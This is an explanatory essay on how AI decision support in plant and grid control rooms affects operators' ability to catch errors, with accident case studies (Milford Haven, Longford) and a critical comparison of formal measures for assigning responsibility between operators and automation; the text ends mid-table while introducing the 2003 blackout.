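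Advice from an AI can improve operators' decisions overall and still make the AI's errors harder to catch. Suppose that operators working alone handle 80 of 100 plant upsets correctly, and that an AI recommends the right action in 95. With the AI's help, the operators follow 94 of its 95 good recommendations and reject one of the five bad ones, so they also handle 95 upsets correctly. The plant is safer, but operators working alone might have handled four of the five upsets that the AI got wrong, and now they handle only one. An employer could reasonably install this AI, but could not reasonably rely on the operators to catch its mistakes.

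### Approval that becomes habit

NERC's white paper on AI in grid control rooms describes how approving an AI's decisions can turn into habit, so requiring a person to approve each decision may not be stricter than asking someone to watch.

If the column's AI asked for approval every minute, the operator would face 720 requests in a shift. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, the operator would see a dangerous one about every 14 shifts, after approving thousands of good ones. An operator who could properly check only 60 requests per shift would have a one in twelve chance of checking the dangerous one, unless something about it stood out.

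Clicking "accept" without checking is a sensible response to the workload. Each check takes time from other units that may need it more, and nearly every check confirms that the AI was right. But the habit makes the approval almost useless as a safeguard, and it leaves a record of 720 approvals with the operator's name on them.

A veto with a time limit has the same weakness, and an operator who is away from the screen approves by default. Sending operators fewer requests, as the control profile's 10% limit on outflow changes does, would help more than stricter instructions to pay attention.

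### The Milford Haven explosion

Operators can also have too many signs that something is wrong. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit, which staff shut down. The disturbance also interrupted the flow of liquid through the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

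One of the cracker's columns, the debutaniser, separates butane from heavier liquid. When flow resumed, the column's outlet valve for liquid stayed shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering until the column filled, and hydrocarbons escaped through its relief valves into the pipes leading to the flare, where refineries burn off unwanted gas.

A drum on that route was supposed to catch any liquid before it reached the flare. The company had modified the equipment for emptying the drum without assessing the possible effects, and the equipment could not remove the liquid fast enough. The drum overfilled, and liquid surged into a corroded outlet pipe that was not designed to carry it. The pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, drifted until they reached a source of ignition, and exploded at 1:23 p.m., roughly five hours after the storm. The explosion injured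 26 people, none of them seriously.

The operators had hours to find the blocked valve, so lack of time alone does not explain the failure. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident. Its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists among the causes control screens that gave no overview of the process. Operators could inspect each part of the unit, but no screen compared the liquid entering the debutaniser with the liquid leaving it. That comparison could have exposed the false valve signal.

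HSE's full investigation report found that in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. That is one every 2.3 seconds, so even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. Diagnosing one fault might take ten minutes, so nobody could have worked through them all. Most of the alarms also had the same high priority, which gave the operators little help in choosing which to ignore.

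HSE also lists poor maintenance and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators had the authority to shut it down, but they saw a valve marked open and a series of problems that each looked as if it could soon be fixed, so they kept going.

No AI was involved at Milford Haven. An AI that grouped the alarms and pointed to the debutaniser might have helped the operators a great deal, but if it had relied on the valve signal, it might have sent them to the wrong place faster.

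### AI support in simulated control rooms

The European research project Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems (CISC) tested AI support on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The simulator had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 people who worked without the AI with 25 who had it. Most were students, many of them taking master's degrees in chemical engineering.

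The AI combined two methods. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge and the plant's physics detected faults, looked ahead by up to ten minutes and recommended a course of action. When the action required an exact setting, a reinforcement learning program supplied it. The participants still made every adjustment themselves.

Each participant handled three faults. The times below are averages in seconds for each group of 21 people. "First step" means switching the relevant control from automatic to manual or its equivalent, and "correction" means making the adjustment the fault required.

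| Fault | First step, no AI | First step, with AI | Correction, no AI | Correction, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The AI group took the first step significantly sooner in both nitrogen faults, by about three minutes, which would be a useful gain in the time available for the column. Correction times differed by a statistically significant amount only when the main nitrogen supply failed. In the temperature fault, which was the most complicated and required help from a worker out in the plant, the groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

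Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the support can reduce mental workload, but the group with the AI did not score significantly lower on the overall workload index. That group did report less frustration. The groups rated their own situation awareness about equally, but the AI group scored lower on it when researchers questioned them during the task.

Those lower scores may be a poor measure of awareness because the two groups answered different questions (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). Participants without the AI had to say which of two alarms needed checking first, and why, while those with the AI had to say what its advice was about. Someone could understand the plant well and answer the question about the AI badly, or the other way round.

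Another analysis from the project, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), is less favourable. It combined the results across faults and found that the plant ended up in nearly the same condition with or without the AI. The AI group recovered faster and followed the operating instructions more accurately, but scored lower on overall performance. The lower score is hard to reconcile with the faster recovery, since the paper defines the score by recovery time. During a flood of alarms, people using the AI struggled both to recover the plant and to follow the recommended values precisely.

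Eye-tracking showed that participants with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the written procedures. Some followed only the AI, at least one relied only on the procedures, and others checked the AI's advice against the procedures. Participants who thought it was important to check the AI opened more of the detailed plant diagrams.

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested values as ideal and counted any departure from them as error, so a participant who correctly rejected a bad suggestion would have scored worse than one who obeyed it. Their experiments therefore show that good advice can speed up a response, but not whether operators would notice bad advice.

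Simpler tools can also help. The full CISC experiment had 92 participants in four groups, and one group's alarm list did not mark which alarms were urgent. Participants rated the help they received in telling urgent alarms from minor ones. In the first fault, the group with the unmarked list gave an average rating of 2.81, while the groups with colour-coded alarms gave average ratings between 4.27 and 4.43. Amazu and colleagues found a similar gap in the other two faults. The ratings measure how helpful people found the colours, not how well they ran the plant. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system for choosing the right procedure in a nuclear plant. The students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide.

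Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. The operators regarded automation as essential because wind, solar and other variable sources require more active balancing, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from past experience with outdated systems and too many tools. Fifteen questionnaires are too few to show how common these views are, but the complaint about too many tools fits what happened at Milford Haven.

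### Designs that help operators catch errors

A plant can calculate whether a distillation column is filling without using its level sensor. If 100 tonnes an hour enter the column and 90 tonnes leave, it is gaining 10 tonnes an hour, whatever the level display shows. Flow meters can be wrong too, but they are unlikely to fail at the same time as the level sensor and in a way that matches its error. An alarm on the difference between inflow and outflow would warn the operator of trouble and provide independent evidence about its cause.

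The CISC system used a similar cross-check on its own advice. During one fault, the probabilistic model recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the reinforcement learning program suggested 5.6. If the program had suggested a number outside that range, such as 9, the operator would have seen only the range. This check catches numbers outside the range, but it would miss a wrong diagnosis by the probabilistic model, because the range itself would then be wrong.

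The order in which an operator receives information may also matter. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports a study of 32 professional pilots deciding whether and where to divert a flight. Some support gave the pilots a finished recommendation, while "continuous support" helped them throughout the decision. Continuous support let them reason forward from the situation and think more about matters outside the system's limits. They also decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. At the column, a display could show the AI's estimate of the inflow, outflow and level throughout the shift, so the operator would already have a view of the column when the AI proposed a change. The pilots' results make this promising, but operators who think more broadly won't necessarily catch more errors.

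In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, although the training did not remove the risk entirely. People who checked less were more likely to follow a false diagnosis.

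Grid operators in the United States may soon get training of this kind. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which has a simulated grid control room. Earlier exercises there with four utilities showed that alarm management was a problem and became worse when operators rotated between workstations. The laboratory's researchers suggested using the same terms everywhere and linking each alarm to a help file. They are now preparing a course in critical thinking, in which operators practise drawing conclusions from evidence and identifying their own assumptions during simulated faults. The example schedule includes 12 hours of training.

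A separate course teaches operators how AI tools go wrong. In one exercise, trainees sort and annotate examples that an AI classified correctly and incorrectly, including false alarms and near misses. Fallon does not report how much either course improves performance. For the distillation column, a comparable exercise would replay the case of the drifted level sensor on a simulator, with the AI cutting the outflow a little each minute, and show operators how long they take to notice the problem.

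## How much of an outcome can be traced to the operator?

Investigators who blame an accident on "operator error" should be able to show how much the operator contributed. Researchers have proposed several formulas for this, but the formulas measure different things. For a single tank of spoiled milk, Douer and Meyer's ResQu measure gives the operator a responsibility of 0, while another formula gives 1, the maximum. ResQu estimates how much of a system's behaviour depends on the operator, on average, over many decisions.

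### Entropy and the ResQu measure

ResQu relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an event has several possible results, each with a probability p, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, anyone who guesses heads will usually be right, and the entropy falls to

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47

A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

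Let Y be the AI's recommendation and Z the action the plant carries out. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The operator's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The operator's share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the action, and 1 if the action is unrelated to the recommendation. In the full version of the model, Y includes everything the AI measured and calculated as well as what it recommended.

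Suppose the AI recommends acting half the time and waiting the other half, and the operator departs from its advice at random 10% of the time. The plant still acts half the time, so H(Z) = 1. The recommendation matches the action 90% of the time, so H(Z|Y) = 0.47, and the operator's share is 0.47. If the operator departs from the advice only 1% of the time, the share is 0.08.

An operator who changes one decision in ten therefore gets a share of nearly half, because entropy rises steeply with the first few surprises. It would be a mistake to read 0.47 as "made 47% of the decisions" or "should pay 47% of the damages". Other operators working with the same AI would score as follows:

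| Operator's behaviour | Resp(Z) |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0 |
| Departs at random 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| Departs at random 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| Departs 10% of the time, always to correct a real error | 0.47 |
| Ignores the AI and flips a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of what the AI recommends | 0 |

(The fourth row assumes that the AI's errors are evenly split between "act" and "wait" and that nothing in its own data reveals them.)

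The score counts random error as contribution, so a tired operator who presses the wrong button one time in ten scores the same as an expert who catches every mistake. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure influence, since errors affect what happens, but a high score doesn't mean the operator deserves credit or blame. In the last row, an operator who reverses every recommendation has a great deal of control yet scores 0, because the AI's output still predicts every action.

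The measure has two other limitations that would matter in a dispute. The formula covers the action Z, such as opening a valve, but not how that action leads to a fire. It also divides influence between only two parties, the human and the automation, so the AI's maker, the engineers who set its limits and a manager who put off a repair would all be counted as part of the automation or left out.

### How the score changes with the AI's ability

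Douer and Meyer analyzed a weapon system in which a machine flags possible targets and a person makes the final decision. They described how well each can tell targets from harmless objects by their detection sensitivity, which is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average reading for a target and the average reading for a harmless object. They assumed that the person knew how good the machine was and combined its advice with their own observations in the best possible way.

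When the machine's sensitivity was more than double the person's, the person's share of responsibility fell below 20%, and when it was more than triple, the share was close to 0. When both were equally good, the person's share was between 40% and 60%. When both were equally poor, it was between 60% and 80%, because advice from a poor machine is hardly worth following.

The person's share was also the same whether the weapon waited for approval or fired unless the person stopped it. By the same reasoning, an operator at the distillation column who must click "accept" could get the same score as one who has 30 seconds to veto. But the model leaves out time, which is the main difference between the two arrangements.

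Since a worse AI raises the operator's share, a manufacturer could make operators look more responsible by selling a less reliable product. A court that treated that share as a measure of fault would then reward the manufacturer for the defect.

### A laboratory test

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students played quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. Each saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of mostly short ones (intact items) or mostly long ones (defects). A red or green square showed an automated aid's classification. For half the students, the two groups of rectangles overlapped heavily, so those students were poor judges.

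Each student did 100 trials with a weak aid, which classified 69% of items correctly, and 100 with a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. The first 50 trials with each aid were mainly for practice. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

A second experiment put 30 more students in the position of poor judges. They used two aids with the same high sensitivity, but one put far more weight on catching defects. It caught 99.6% of them, but it also flagged 65% of the intact items. Across both experiments, the students' shares were:

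| Students | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judges | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Poor judges | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Good judges | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Good judges | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Poor judges (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Poor judges (second experiment) | Strong, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages. This shows that the six points lie close to a straight line, but the correlation could be this high even if the measured shares were all above the predictions or varied less than they did. When the prediction rose by 10 percentage points, the measured share rose by only about 6. When poor judges used a strong aid with matching priorities, the model was wrong by more than 30 points both times.

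Those students overestimated themselves, and their extra "responsibility" largely made the results worse. In the first experiment, they and the strong aid together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the colour of the square.

The students' ratings of how much they had contributed closely followed the measured shares, but the ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had departed from its advice.

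The experiments support using ResQu to compare designs, for example to predict which of two alarm systems will leave operators with more influence, but not using a predicted share as evidence of what a particular operator did. The students were also mostly engineering undergraduates, and they found out after every trial whether they had been right, which control room operators seldom do.

### A dairy where the operator's share was zero

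*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. Each of the factory's 30 milk tanks had a simple sensor, not an AI, that alerted the control room when the tank was empty. The operator then pressed a button, and the system flushed the tank with detergent so that staff could refill it.

About once a month, one of the 30 sensors short-circuits and reports that a tank is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk. Workers usually notice about five minutes later, when green product comes down the production line. An operator who suspects a false alert can check the tank, but has to leave the control room for about 15 minutes, climb a ladder and open the lid.

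A tank of milk lasts four hours on average and cleaning takes one, so each tank produces 4.8 true alerts a day. Over a month of 27 working days, the whole factory has nearly 3,900 true alerts and one false one, so about 99.975% of alerts are correct. Operators remember roughly when they last filled each tank, and they estimated that 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty.

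A wrong flush costs an average of 5,040 shekels in milk and detergent. A needless check costs 750 shekels in lost production. Suppose an alert arrives and the operator believes the tank still holds milk. The sensor is so much more reliable than the operator's memory that the chance of a false alert is still only about 0.2%. The average cost of each choice is then:

- Flush: 0.00225 × 5,040 = 11 shekels
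- Check: 0.99775 × 750 = 748 shekels

The cheapest policy is to obey every alert, even a suspicious one. Over a month, the false alert would cost about 5,000 shekels, whereas checking every tank would cost about 2.9 million. If the operator obeys every alert, the sensor determines everything the operator does, so H(Z|Y) = 0 and the operator's share is also 0. Douer and colleagues conclude that an operator who obeys a false alert has no causal responsibility for the loss.

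The dairy paper's formula contains a slip that doesn't affect this result. If X is the operator's action and Y is the alert, the numerator expands to H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the action and the alert. The original ResQu paper gives this correctly, but the dairy and laboratory papers subtract H(X) instead of H(Y). At the dairy, the action and the alert have the same entropy, so both versions give 0.

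In other cases the difference is large. Suppose an AI recommends acting 10% of the time, and the operator ignores it and flips a coin. Then H(X) = 1, H(Y) = 0.47 and H(X,Y) = 1.47. The correct formula gives a share of 1, and the formula with the error gives 0.47. Anyone using the measure should take the formula from the original paper.

### What the dairy's staff thought

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five of the factory's staff: a control room operator, a shift supervisor, a production line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. Each rated how properly the operator in the story had acted and how responsible the operator was for the loss, from 0% to 100%.

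In the worst incident, the operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined 2,000 litres of milk worth 10,000 shekels. The shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier but was out of the room. One respondent, a control room operator, assigned little responsibility to the operator in the story, because the alerts are reliable and obeying them is normal practice. The other four respondents assigned full or nearly full responsibility. Several said the operator should have consulted the supervisor.

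In the second incident, a tired operator flushed a tank that staff had filled a few hours earlier, at a cost of 2,000 shekels. An alert at that point seemed plausible, and the supervisor and the two managers now held the operator only partly responsible. The production worker still held the operator fully responsible.

In the third case, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found the tank empty. The delay cost 750 shekels. Most of the five thought the operator was right to check, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay. An operator at this factory could apparently be held responsible both for trusting an alert and for doubting one.

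Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, and five people at one factory can't show how common such views are. The researchers also compare the pattern to the known bias of holding other people more responsible than oneself, and say that their laboratory study found it too. In the laboratory paper, however, students rated another person's responsibility much like their own.

The staff may not have been wrong, either. The questionnaire asked whether the operator was "responsible for the losses", and a manager could easily take that to mean role responsibility, since flushing the tanks correctly was the operator's job regardless of the result of the entropy calculation.

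### When checking the tank pays

The result of zero depends on how likely the operator thinks a false alert is. If that chance is p, flushing costs an average of p × 5,040 shekels and checking costs (1 − p) × 750. The two are equal when

p = 750 / (750 + 5,040) = 0.13

So checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%. A vague feeling that the tank is full raises that chance to only 0.2%, so the paper's conclusion holds by a wide margin for most alerts.

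Someone who knew that the tank had been full half an hour earlier would have much better evidence that the alert was false. Suppose sensors are equally likely to fail at any point in the four hours that a tank holds milk. One false alert in eight would then come within half an hour of filling, or about 0.125 a month across the factory. Checking these early alerts is worthwhile if more than 13% of them are false, which means fewer than about 0.84 true ones a month, since 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.84) = 0.13. The paper doesn't report how often a tank empties so quickly. But a tank that usually lasts four hours should very rarely run dry in 30 minutes, so the chance of a false alert might well be above 13%. The tank in the worst incident was also fuller than average, and with 10,000 shekels at stake, checking is worthwhile if that chance is above 7%.

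The supervisor knew this, but it is unclear from the story whether the operator did. If the operator didn't know, obeying the alert was still the best choice, and the loss came partly from the way the factory shared information. If the alert had shown the time since the last filling, the operator would have had a good reason to stop.

The calculation also gives the operator only two choices, flushing the tank or spending 15 minutes checking it. The staff suggested a third, asking the supervisor. When the operator has a vague doubt, flushing loses an average of 11 shekels, so calling the supervisor would be worthwhile if it settled the matter for less. If the model included that option, obeying every alert would no longer be the best policy, and the operator's share would no longer be exactly 0.

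Finally, the share of 0 applies to an ideal operator. Douer and colleagues did not record what the factory's operators did when alerts arrived. If some of them sometimes go and check, as in the third incident, their measured share would be above 0, just as the students' shares were higher than the model predicted.

### Judging a single decision

ResQu relies on entropy, which describes a pattern over many decisions, so it cannot be applied to a single accident. It also assumes that the pattern is stable, which it may not be if the operator is learning the job or getting tired. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two further measures for single events. Its motivating example is the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems, and whose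 chief executive resigned. Whether ignoring the warning was unreasonable depends partly on how many false warnings the systems produced. The paper outlines a calculation but does not carry it out.

The first measure estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares three sets of beliefs: what a rational person would conclude from the machine's output alone, from their own observations alone, and from both together. If D is the distance between two sets of beliefs, the person's share is

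D(both, machine only) / [D(both, machine only) + D(both, own only)]

The share is high when the combined conclusion is close to what the person's own observations suggested. The second measure is how reasonable the action was:

reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))

Here U is the expected value of an action given everything the person knew. The best available action always scores 1, and worse ones score less.

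A person can have a large share in a bad outcome without having made a bad decision. In the paper's example, a machine warns of an event that occurs 20% of the time. The warning alone would raise the probability to 72%, the person's own reading alone would put it at 1%, and the two together put it at 8%. The person dismisses the warning, the event turns out to be real, and the loss is 20 points. The person supplied 79% of the information, but the decision scores 1 for reasonableness because dismissing the warning had an expected value of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for accepting it.

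The reasonableness score is flawed, however, because it depends on the units. In the example, accepting the warning was 16 points worse than dismissing it, so its score is e^(−16), which is practically 0. If every value were written in units of ten points, the difference would be 1.6 and the score would be 0.20, although the decision would be the same. At the dairy, an operator who went to check on a vague doubt would score almost 0 with costs in shekels and 0.48 with costs in thousands of shekels. A score of 1 is the same in any units, so it could reasonably support an operator's defence. Lower scores mean little unless both sides have agreed on the units.

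These measures are also of little use when the operator did nothing. Douer and Meyer give the human a contribution of zero if the machine alone chose and carried out the action, as when a car brakes by itself. By that rule, the operator in the distillation column fire would get zero even after ignoring a clear alarm for half an hour.

### Would the outcome have changed?

Counterfactual measures can deal with inaction, because they ask whether the outcome would have been different if someone had behaved differently. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility as

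1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this person's conduct made the difference. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. Anything that was not a cause scores 0.

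Three versions of the column fire show how the measure works in a plant:

| What happened | Delayed repair | AI's cuts to the outflow | Operator's failure to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor drifted, and an override would have worked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One sensor drifted, but no override could have come in time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two sensors drifted, either of which would have misled the AI, and an override would have worked | 1/2 for each repair | 1 | 1 |

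The operator's score is 1 if there was time to act and 0 if there wasn't, so both sides would probably argue about the time budget. In the third version, repairing one sensor would have prevented the fire only if someone had also repaired the other, so N = 1 for each delay.

Lawyers use a similar idea, the NESS test, to check whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the definition of causation that underlies these scores. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the degree of responsibility also qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

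The scores do not add up to 1, so they can't be used directly to divide compensation among the parties. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American law sometimes holds one wrongdoer no less responsible when another also caused the harm. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score.

The measure also does not reflect the size of a contribution. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear only 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. The paper gives each person a degree of 1/2, but this looks like a mistake, since removing either load would have saved the porch and each should therefore score 1. Chockler and Halpern propose adding weights so that the person with the larger load scores higher. But under their formula, anyone whose conduct was critical on its own still scores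 1, so the weights would not separate these two people.

A separate measure, the degree of blame, takes account of what a person knew. It averages the person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and none of them knows which. The marksman who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Before firing, each had a one in ten chance of having the bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

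The same calculation can use what a person ought to have known. Suppose the refinery's maintenance manager thought there was a 10% chance that the drifting sensor would lead to an overfilled column, but anyone who had read the maintenance records would have put it at 60%. If the delayed repair was critical, the manager's degree of blame is 0.1 based on what the manager believed and 0.6 based on what the manager should have known. The formula does not determine which standard to use, and that choice may be the main point in dispute.

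*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility into shares that add up to 1. The method considers every order in which people could join a group, and each person's share is the fraction of orders in which their joining changes the outcome. Suppose that stopping a leak required a field worker and either the operator or the supervisor to direct the work, and none of them acted. Chockler and Halpern's method, as the paper interprets it, would give each person 1/2, because each belongs to a pair that could have stopped the leak. The Shapley value gives the field worker 2/3, because the field worker belongs to both pairs, and the other two 1/6 each. These shares are not ready for use in court, because they measure how hard each person was to do without, and the field worker may simply have been waiting for instructions.

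### Would a person working alone have made the same mistake?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, compare a joint system with a person working alone. In their main case, the AI decides when it is confident and otherwise passes the decision to a human. An error is *avoidable* if the human alone would have got the case right, and *inevitable* if the human would have got it wrong too. They assign responsibility as follows:

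| Type of error | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | Usually not | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
| Inevitable | No | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
| Inevitable | Yes | The human who decided |

A test of this method used a set of chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The joint system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. Only two of the inevitable errors were in cases the AI had referred to the stand-in doctor, who was therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors.

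Qi and colleagues attribute more than half of the errors to the AI and its designers, even though asking for help would have changed nothing. They admit that this may seem counterintuitive, but they think an AI should always consider whether a human could help, so they judge it by that standard rather than by the effect on the patient. This rule makes sense for encouraging better design, but it does not measure causal responsibility.

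The framework is useful because it includes the designer of the handover rule among those who may be responsible. At the column, that would be whoever decided when the AI should hand control back. But the framework assumes that investigators know what the human would have done alone. In the experiment, the second network could be run alone. It never saw the first network's answers, so it could not be misled by them, whereas a real doctor or operator might be. The framework also fits supervisory control poorly, because under it the operator bears no responsibility if the AI never asked for help, no matter how many alarms the operator ignored.

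### One ruined tank under five measures

Suppose a dairy operator with no special reason for doubt obeys a false alert and ruins a tank of milk. Each measure gives a different result:

| Measure | Result for the operator | What it could support in a dispute | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResQu | 0 | That the job gives operators little influence over the flushing of tanks | What happened on this occasion |
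| Reasonableness | 1 | That obeying was the best choice at the time | How bad a worse choice would have been |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | That the milk would have survived if the operator had not pressed the button | How to divide the cost |
| Degree of blame | 0.00025 | That the operator had almost no reason to expect the loss | What the operator should have known |
| Qi and colleagues | The operator is responsible only if they would have made the same mistake without the sensor | That the alert system introduced the error | What the operator would have done without it |

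An employer could truthfully tell a court that the operator's degree of responsibility was 1, and the operator could truthfully say it was 0, because they would be using the same term for different quantities. An expert witness who presents any of these numbers should therefore have to state what it measures, which operator choices the model included, and where the probabilities came from.

The degree of blame is probably the most important result here, and it is very sensitive to the facts. It is 1 in 4,000 for an operator with no special information, but it could be several hundred times higher for one who had watched the supervisor fill the tank half an hour earlier.

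## Where did blame go after accidents in automated plants and grids?

Early accounts of three large failures of automated systems mostly blamed one party, but official investigators later found several causes. The failures were an explosion at an Australian gas plant in 1998, a blackout in the United States and Canada in 2003, and a blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025. None of the investigations traced the failure to machine learning, and the automation consisted of conventional controllers, protective relays and ordinary software. The cases are still relevant to AI because operators depended on machines whose condition they could not fully see, and because several parties each controlled part of what happened.

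### The Longford gas plant explosion

Esso's plant at Longford, Victoria, separated natural gas from heavier hydrocarbons. Gas rose through tall vessels while cool oil, called "lean" oil, ran down and absorbed the heavier hydrocarbons. Heaters then drove them out of the oil, now called "rich" oil, and pumps sent the lean oil round again. Automatic controllers held levels, flows and temperatures near their setpoints. A panel operator watched the readings in the control room, while other operators worked among the equipment.

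On 25 September 1998, too much liquid collected at the bottom of one vessel, and some spilled into the rich oil. Kenney, Boult and Pitblado, in *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*, explain that more of the stream than usual then turned to vapour, which cooled it. The pumps that circulated warm lean oil stopped, and the operators could not restart them for about four hours. One heat exchanger, which normally used the warm oil to heat a colder stream, fell to about −48 °C.

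The operators could see from the frost on the outside that the exchanger was far too cold, but not that the steel had become brittle and could crack if heated suddenly. When they tried the obvious remedy of bringing back the warm oil, the exchanger broke open, at about 12:26 p.m. The escaping gas reached a boiler some distance away, caught fire and exploded. Two employees, Peter Wilson and John Lowery, died, and eight others were injured. *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, a summary by the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience, estimates that the loss of gas affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about A$1.3 billion.

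The state government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to question witnesses. In its final submission, Esso singled out James Ward, the panel operator on duty. *Sit-in at Esso gas plant after worker blamed for explosion* (Marshall, 1999) reported that the plant's control operators responded with a sit-in and a resolution deploring the company's treatment of Ward.

Evidence to the inquiry had already suggested a different explanation. Grant Cummings, a control room operator, testified that in 17 years Esso had never directed him to read the plant's operating manuals. *Gas commission highlights safety problems* (Spindler, 1999) reports that the company had also never taught him the lowest safe temperatures for the equipment. Without knowing those temperatures, an operator had no reason to think that warming the exchanger was more dangerous than leaving it cold.

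In its June 1999 report, the Commission rejected Esso's case against Ward. It said the main cause was the "failure of Esso to equip its employees with appropriate knowledge" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 1999). That outlet openly took the workers' side, but AIDR's neutral summary gives the same finding and adds that supervisors and senior managers also lacked the necessary knowledge. The Commission also found that Esso had not systematically assessed the plant's hazards.

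The operators did help cause the accident, since the exchanger might not have broken if they had left it cold. Esso's submission treated their role as proof that they were at fault. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who gave expert evidence to the inquiry, argued that companies often do this after major accidents. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), an essay on Hopkins's work, lists training, operating plans and hazard analysis among the wider causes. The company was responsible for these, and no panel operator could have fixed them during a shift.

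A criminal court reached a similar conclusion in 2001, when a jury convicted Esso of eleven breaches of workplace safety law. The judge fined the company A$2 million, a record at the time but about 0.15% of the estimated cost of the accident. Esso later paid A$32.5 million to settle a class action by businesses whose property the gas cut had damaged.

An AI controller would probably not have recognized the danger either. Records of normal operation would have contained no example of a frozen exchanger to train on, and a simulator would have modeled brittle steel only if an engineer had thought to include it. Esso had not done the hazard assessment that might have prompted someone to think of it. A simple interlock that blocked warm oil from entering a vessel below a minimum temperature would have worked equally well with a person or an AI in control.

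### The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, an area with about 50 million people lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) puts the lost demand at 61,800 megawatts and notes that some places had no electricity for two days. In the first hours, American and Canadian officials each suggested that the trouble had started in the other country. Later, many people blamed a software fault at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility.

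The software fault was real. U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs a sequence that began in Ohio well before the lights went out:

| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators could see |
|---|---|---|
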